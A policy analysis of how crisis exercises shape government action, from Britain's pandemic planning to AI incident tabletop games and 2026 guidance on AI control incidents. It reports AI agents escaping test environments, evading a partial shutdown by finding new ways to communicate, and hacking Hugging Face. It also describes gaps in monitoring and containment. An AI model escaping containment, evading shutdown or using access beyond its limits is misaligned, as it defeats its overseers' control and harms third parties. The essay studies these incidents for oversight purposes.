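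They trace much of the trouble to incentives. Political attention is strongest just after a disaster, but changing equipment, training and habits takes years. Organisations often review their own performance and have reason to avoid embarrassing themselves. Their reports may describe what went wrong without explaining why, and may never reach others who could use them. Exercises could test whether behaviour has changed, but organisers often make them too easy or too artificial for that.

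Hallett reached similar conclusions from British documents 18 years later. Officials moved staff from distant risks to urgent ones, and the Cabinet Office had reordered its priorities for at least 32 emergencies since 2009. People changed jobs and took their knowledge with them. Officials also produced long documents and new committees instead of laboratories or stockpiles, and used jargon that hid how much remained undone.

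If Hallett is right about lost memory, an archive would help a good deal. It would help less if Donahue and Tuohy are right that officials who know about a gap may still have little reason to close it. The history of Cygnus supports their view, since the people running the readiness board knew exactly what was unfinished. Alice fits the memory explanation better. An archive costs little, so a government might as well have one, but a published action plan with names and dates puts more pressure on the people responsible.

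### Gaps left open on purpose

A list of unfinished recommendations can make a government look more negligent than it was. Exercises produce far more proposals than any government can fund, and money spent on them is not available for immediate needs such as overcrowded hospitals. Hallett accepts that elected politicians must make these choices, and that exercises are costly and may prepare for the wrong risk.

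Suppose, using invented figures, that keeping a testing network ready to expand costs £200 million a year, and that the chance of a pandemic that needs it is 2 per cent a year. On average, the network is worth having if it would save more than £10 billion in such a pandemic. If the chance were 0.5 per cent, it would have to save more than £40 billion. In 2017, reasonable people could have disagreed about all these numbers. Hallett thinks investment in testing and tracing would plainly have been worthwhile. Given the cost of COVID-19, she is probably right, but she was judging with knowledge that ministers did not have.

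Yellowhammer is another example of how work on one emergency can speed up the response to a second, even while it delays the plans written for the second. Oliver Dowden, a Cabinet Office minister at the time, told the Inquiry that Yellowhammer had made the country "match fit" for COVID-19. Dowden was defending his own department's choices, but the government had in fact recruited about 15,000 extra staff whom it could redeploy, built up stocks of critical medicines and learned more about supply chains.

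This defence works only where somebody made a choice. If a minister weighs the cost of a testing network against the risk and rejects the network, others can examine that decision. Nobody rejected Alice's 12 actions, so the defence does not cover them. The Inquiry's proposal that governments publish the costs and benefits of accepting a risk would help to distinguish recommendations that governments chose to reject from those they dropped without a decision.

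Even when a gap found in an exercise remains open, partial work on it can help people who have to improvise later. After Cygnus, officials drafted a pandemic influenza bill. Drafters drew on it for the Coronavirus Act, which went through Parliament in under a week in March 2020. This is the clearest British case of an exercise shortening the time needed to obtain authority, although the government imposed the first lockdown in England under a 1984 public health law. HHS's estimate of how many masks health workers would need was similarly useful when Kadlec approached manufacturers.

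The record has to contain something usable, and people have to be able to find it. Cygnus produced a draft that lawyers could adapt within days. In January 2020, officials who wanted to know how South Korea had quarantined about 17,000 people during MERS could not look it up, because nobody had written the paper.

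## What governments and AI developers have changed since the AI exercises

Several measures adopted in 2025 and 2026 resemble what players in the AI exercises asked for. Only one has a documented link to an exercise, and a US cybersecurity agency ran that exercise, which was not one of the takeoff games. Most of the others either followed real incidents in the summer of 2026 or were under way before RAND published its findings.

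### The CISA exercises and their playbook

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps American companies and public bodies defend their computer systems. On 13 June 2024 it ran its first tabletop exercise on an AI security incident, a four-hour session with more than 50 AI experts from government and technology firms, MeriTalk reported. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the agency then drafted a playbook on how government and industry should work together in such an incident, and tested it in a second exercise with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. It published the finished playbook in January 2025, about seven months after the first session.

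Few exercises contribute to an official playbook, as these two did. CISA said in its press release that about 150 specialists had shaped the playbook through the exercises, which Microsoft and Scale AI hosted. The claim is credible, since the people who would use the playbook saw a draft at the second exercise. But CISA set up the exercises partly to help write the playbook, so they probably affected its contents more than the decision to create it.

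The playbook explains how a company can voluntarily share information about an incident or a weakness in an AI system, and what CISA may do with that information. It could save time when a company finds something alarming and doesn't know whom to call. Because it is only guidance, it gives nobody new legal powers or money.

There is no public sign that anyone has used CISA's playbook in a real incident, and by the spring of 2026 the agency was poorly placed to handle calls from companies. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reported that CISA had never replaced its chief AI officer, who left in 2025. Other agencies had also received access to Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, before CISA did. An industry source told Axios that staff cuts and doubts about the agency's future had made it harder for companies to know with whom to share threat intelligence,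 which is roughly the question CISA had written the playbook to answer. That account comes from one anonymous source, but the problem resembles what happened to HHS's liaison with FEMA before COVID-19, where a sensible fix depended on a person who soon left.

The White House has since set up an AI task force, but CISA was "nowhere to be seen" in the project, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026). A month later, experts quoted in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) warned that without CISA, the group could stumble in its work with infrastructure operators. CISA still has a role, since it helped write federal guidance on AI incidents in October 2026. But companies have less reason to follow a reporting procedure if they doubt that the agency receiving their reports can act.

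### Agents with no known owner

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing got out of their closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. This was a small, real version of RAND's Robot Insurgency problem. It did far less damage than RAND had imagined, but unlike the exercises, it has real dates. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) compiles most of the dates below from a talk that OpenAI gave at a security conference.

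| Date in 2026 | Event | Days from first internet access |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents gain indirect access to the internet | 0 |
| 4 July | Their activity causes an outage; OpenAI revokes stolen credentials and fixes the flaw | 39 |
| 8 July | Agents find a new way to pass messages to one another | 43 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an attack by autonomous AI agents | 51 |
| 19 July | OpenAI identifies the attack on its own systems and starts revoking more credentials | 54 |
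| 20 July | OpenAI realises that its agents attacked Hugging Face | 55 |
| 5 August | OpenAI presents its timeline | 71 |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its official report | 92 |
| 16 October | Federal agencies publish guidance on such incidents | 143 |

Detection and diagnosis took most of the 55 days. OpenAI acted on 4 July but addressed only a symptom, and the agents were communicating again four days later. In the Washington run of the AI Futures Project's exercise, a shutdown also failed because it was incomplete, although the players knew what they were shutting down.

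OpenAI then found out almost by accident that it was responsible. On 16 July it asked Hugging Face whether it had been affected. Four days later it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials found in its internal investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attackers had used them. *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* (Stimson, 2026) puts the delay at a week, presumably counting from the attack rather than from Hugging Face's announcement.

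RAND's designers had also allowed a week for attribution in Robot Insurgency, but the match is a coincidence because they chose that figure to move the story along. The incident is more relevant to another finding from the exercise. Players thought the government would need AI companies to explain what an unfamiliar agent was and where it came from. In July, OpenAI didn't know that agents it had trained were responsible. A legal right to OpenAI's information would have given investigators its internal records, which might have helped, but on 17 July the company could not have told them whose agents these were.

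The incident supports the players' list of actions that are right whoever is to blame. Hugging Face cancelled the stolen credentials before anyone had identified the attacker. A victim can often cut off an intruder without knowing who owns it, but a government choosing whether to confront China or ask for its help must soon decide who is responsible.

Outsiders had to wait for a full explanation. Three days after OpenAI understood what had happened, the FBI was declining to comment and others were asking for more transparency, according to *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026). OpenAI's official account of the failures, covered in *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* (Washenko, 2026), came out 37 days after the company understood what had happened. That is fairly quick for a thorough investigation but much too slow to help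 during a crisis.

### The gaps in December 2026

Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies besides OpenAI also said that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations that summer, according to *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026). Many of the companies' researchers thought that hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes were possible.

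On 16 October, 88 days after OpenAI made the connection, the US standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test advanced AI agents. The title uses "super intelligence" because the US government now prefers that term for AI in general. The agencies refer to the incidents in their introduction and say they built on existing cybersecurity standards. Several of the practices overlap with what RAND's players wanted, but real incidents are enough to explain them. The sequence fits Danzig's view that policy in such fields changes after a shock.

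The table compares the main requests from the exercises with the measures publicly known to exist. "Resembles" means that a measure does part of what players wanted, but no known document links it to an exercise.

| What players lacked | What exists in December 2026 | Link to an exercise |
|---|---|---|
| A procedure for sharing information on incidents | CISA's voluntary playbook | Traced to CISA's two exercises |
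| An agreed threshold for a crisis | Advice that each company set its own severity criteria | Resembles |
| Independent technical assessment | Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI; outside auditors promised at six companies | Resembles |
| Fast attribution | Advice that companies open a channel for reports from victims | Resembles, but only slightly |
| Information from developers | Reporting deadlines in California, New York and EU rules | Resembles; drafted before RAND's findings came out |
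| A shutdown plan | Advice on stopping agents that a company is training or testing | Resembles; does not cover machines in wider use |
| International arrangements that activate quickly | A British proposal for talks in 2027 | Resembles; still a proposal |
| A back channel to China | Nothing public | None |

Another reason the effect of RAND's call for contingency plans is hard to trace is that RAND was already making it at about the time the first group played Robot Insurgency, or slightly before. On 25 March 2025 Jim Mitre, who runs the RAND division behind the exercises, asked a Senate subcommittee to have plans ready for a loss of control over AI and for a Chinese technological surprise, in his testimony *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre 2025). If a US government adopts such a plan, the exercise will have added detail and some former officials'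 support to an existing RAND recommendation.

### Thresholds and reporting deadlines

Officials in the European exercises lost time because nobody had agreed when a run of cyberattacks becomes a national crisis. As a starting point, the October guidance defines a "control incident" as an event in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that break the limits its operator set. A near-miss is an event that could easily have become a control incident. The agencies ask each company to write its own criteria and severity scores, and they list incident severity scores among the areas for future work. Until there is a common scale, two companies could rate the same event differently, and ministers would still have no agreed threshold for calling a cabinet meeting.

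The definition is also hard to apply quickly. If an outsider tricked an agent into an attack, the agencies would class the agent's actions as instructed, so responders have to find out whether anyone gave the order before they can classify the incident. On 16 July, nobody could have determined this for the Hugging Face attack. A trigger meant to save time would work better if it depended on effects, such as AI agents taking control of a company's servers, with the cause investigated later.

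The agencies come closer to a real trigger when they ask companies for a control policy that sets out responses to defined scenarios and enforces them automatically. A company that follows this advice has decided in advance how to respond, much as the UN agencies did for the floods in Bangladesh, but the policy applies only inside that company.

Lawmakers have gone further in requiring developers to report incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, gives large AI developers 15 days to tell the state's emergency services office about a critical safety incident, and 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The accompanying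 voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

These time limits run only from when the developer learns of the incident. In the Hugging Face case, the company went public within three days of understanding what its agents had done, which would have met even the five-day limit. The serious delay was the eight weeks before that, which no reporting deadline would have shortened. California's definition might not have covered the incident. It includes loss of control that causes death or injury, and some cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Nobody has reported any injuries from the July attack.

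The dates also make it unlikely that these rules came from RAND's exercises. New York's legislature passed its bill in June 2025, the EU code appeared in July, and California's governor signed that state's bill in September. RAND did not publish its Robot Insurgency findings until October. Someone who played in the spring could have suggested an idea to a legislator, but there is no evidence that anyone did.

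The European exercises came later still. Shamir and colleagues based them on the 2026 International AI Safety Report, so the EU reporting duty probably already applied when officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played them. The officials still found that they depended on whatever the developer chose to share. A government can learn from an incident report that something went wrong, but the players wanted to know what the model could do next, which requires testing it.

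### Evaluators and auditors

Outside specialists now have better access to the two leading American developers. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, would have access like that of employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They also publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

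Such access could make diagnosis much faster. In RAND's Two Moonshots scenario, the players had to decide whether to believe a company that said it had built AGI. An evaluator who already works in the building, knows the systems and has seen the test results could give an opinion within days, while an outsider would first have to negotiate access.

Anthropic compares the METR staff to resident bank examiners. The two have similar access, but bank examiners work for a regulator that can order a bank to act. METR can publish a worrying report, but a government then has to read it, believe it and find the power to respond. The players wanted assessments that the state could call on, but both of these arrangements are private agreements between companies and nonprofits.

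Johnson reports that critics think Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a few little-known research groups, including METR, and ask why they don't use established cybersecurity or incident response firms. The objection has some force, because judging whether a model is dangerous and tracking an intruder through a network are different skills, and a company in OpenAI's position on 16 July needs both. METR also now works inside both companies, which lets it compare them, but a crisis affecting both would stretch the same small organisation.

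The White House has asked for something similar from more companies. Six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The deadlines implement an accord signed with President Trump on 29 September. The arrangement names organisations and sets deadlines, so it resembles a set of corrective actions more than most exercise recommendations do. However, it is voluntary, and the deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before the minimum standards for internal controls are due on 31 January 2027.

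None of these arrangements has clearly fixed the weak point, which is detection. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch their models in test environments, because there is too much data for people to read. The three agencies warn in their guidance against relying on AI monitors alone. They are probably right, but a company that wants more human oversight has to choose which small fraction of the records people will read.

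### Shutting systems down

All four Robot Insurgency groups wanted to shut down infected machines and doubted that the government could do it. The October guidance covers the narrower case of developers stopping their own agents. The agencies advise developers to build ways to block, contain or terminate agents quickly, to write policies on when to take a model or a test offline, and to verify that containment works before letting agents resume. That verification would have been useful on 4 July, when OpenAI fixed one route and the agents found another.

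Johnson reports that the agencies also want senior executives to be more involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, once they have heard the risks. This is sensible for restarts, where a few days' delay does little harm, but it could delay an urgent pause, particularly at night or on a holiday. A company could avoid the problem by letting any engineer on duty stop an agent and requiring an executive's approval only to restart it. Elsewhere in the guidance, the agencies recommend automatic enforcement, which is consistent with stopping an agent without waiting for an executive.

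None of this helps with agents that have already spread to other people's computers, or with the driverless vehicles, robots and control systems in RAND's scenario. One lesson Smith and colleagues drew from the games was that the government needs to know which of these machines are in use across the country. Without a list, it would first have to find out whom to contact, while a developer can reach its own servers in minutes.

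One measure in the guidance might speed up attribution. The agencies ask companies to create a channel for outsiders to report incidents. If every large developer had one, a victim like Hugging Face could send samples of the attackers' activity to all of them on the first day and ask each to check its logs. This would cost little and require no new technology. It would not identify agents built by a criminal group or a hostile state, and a developer with poor records might wrongly rule itself out.

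### Talking to other governments

Officials in the European exercises wanted international arrangements that could activate quickly, but Britain has proposed a slower approach. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and said that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists the compact's subjects as human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

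Incident disclosure is the part of the compact most relevant to response time. If governments agreed in advance what they would tell one another and how soon, officials would not have to negotiate over each warning while AI agents spread. It is not known whether the compact will be that specific. Large groups of states can usually agree on a statement of principles, but that would leave governments to negotiate the details during a crisis.

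The UK AI Security Institute helped develop the European exercises, so their findings could inform British policy. But no public evidence connects Burnham's proposal with the exercises, and it has other plausible origins, including a summer in which AI agents escaped. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, and Britain's experience after Cygnus is a reason to watch how often it meets.

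China belongs to the G20, so its officials will attend the talks alongside the Americans. But RAND's players wanted a back channel, and neither the talks nor the other measures described here create one. Governments might not announce a back channel, so the lack of public evidence for one counts for less than it would for a law or a playbook.

### Who has practised since

The European exercises remain the best-documented government drills on an AI crisis reported in 2026. Members of the US House of Representatives have also taken part in a tabletop exercise, in which they weighed responses to simulated Chinese cyberattacks on US infrastructure during a crisis over Taiwan (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*).

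Legislators are useful players in such a game because they can pass laws and approve money, which RAND's simulated cabinet meetings left out. Bera held an early hearing on the coronavirus after playing Clade X, which suggests that a legislator may remember the experience. But in this game the players knew that China was attacking. The report appeared on 22 July, two days after OpenAI had worked out that no hostile state was behind an attack by AI agents. A lawmaker who had practised only for attacks by a state might be quick to assume that a state was behind an attack like that one.

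The October guidance recommends that companies run drills on detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting control incidents. RAND's exercises leave out detection. A developer could test it by having a trusted team imitate an escaped agent on an isolated copy of its systems, without telling the staff who watch the monitors, and measuring how long they take to notice. The result could be compared with OpenAI's timeline, in which 39 days passed between the agents' first internet access and the outage that made the company act. The advice is voluntary and companies have no obvious reason to publish a bad result, so outsiders may find it hard to know whether the drills happen.

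### How quickly findings age

An exercise describes a crisis involving AI of a certain ability, and that ability changes while analysts are writing up their notes. One measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI model completes half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Over *t* months, the time horizon therefore grows by a factor of

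2^(t / 3.6)

| Interval | Months | Growth at the current pace |
|---|---|---|
| A summary published a month after play | 1 | 1.2 times |
| UK Covid-19 Inquiry's limit for publishing findings | 3 | 1.8 times |
| Robot Insurgency, from first run to report | about 6 | about 3 times |
| CISA, from first exercise to playbook | 7 | nearly 4 times |
| UK government's limit for publishing findings | 12 | about 10 times |

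The figures apply today's pace to every interval, which probably overstates growth during the earlier ones. METR's time horizon for the best public models rose from about an hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026, doubling about every 4.2 months, though METR's move to harder tasks complicates the comparison. At that slower pace, the time horizon would grow about sevenfold during a year's delay. A model that can do tasks ten times as long is not ten times as dangerous, so the growth factor is only a guide to how different the technology will be.

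RAND says its exercises are set 12 to 18 months ahead, but the summary of its Robot Insurgency scenario puts the attack in late 2025 or early 2026. RAND published the report in October 2025, leaving at most a few months to act on its recommendations before the scenario's attack. These included physical shutdown switches in robots and vehicles, which manufacturers would need years to design and install.

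Some of the assumptions in RAND's scenario are out of date. RAND asked players to assume that weaknesses in computer systems would remain much like those of 2025. By the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents were finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws, so an inventory of known weaknesses would now protect a government less than the players might have hoped. CISA's playbook predates METR's one-hour measurement, so the regular updates the agency promised matter more than the original text.

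Findings about institutions stay valid longer than technical assumptions do. Robot Insurgency players said in 2025 that the government depended on private companies for expertise and could not shut machines down selectively. Officials in the later European exercises found that they had no agreed threshold for a crisis. These findings still hold now that AI is faster. Analysts could therefore publish the technical assumptions within weeks, while they still describe current models, and the slower institutional analysis afterwards. The short Day After format suits this schedule, and RAND could rerun an old scenario with current AI faster than it could review a report on last year's AI.
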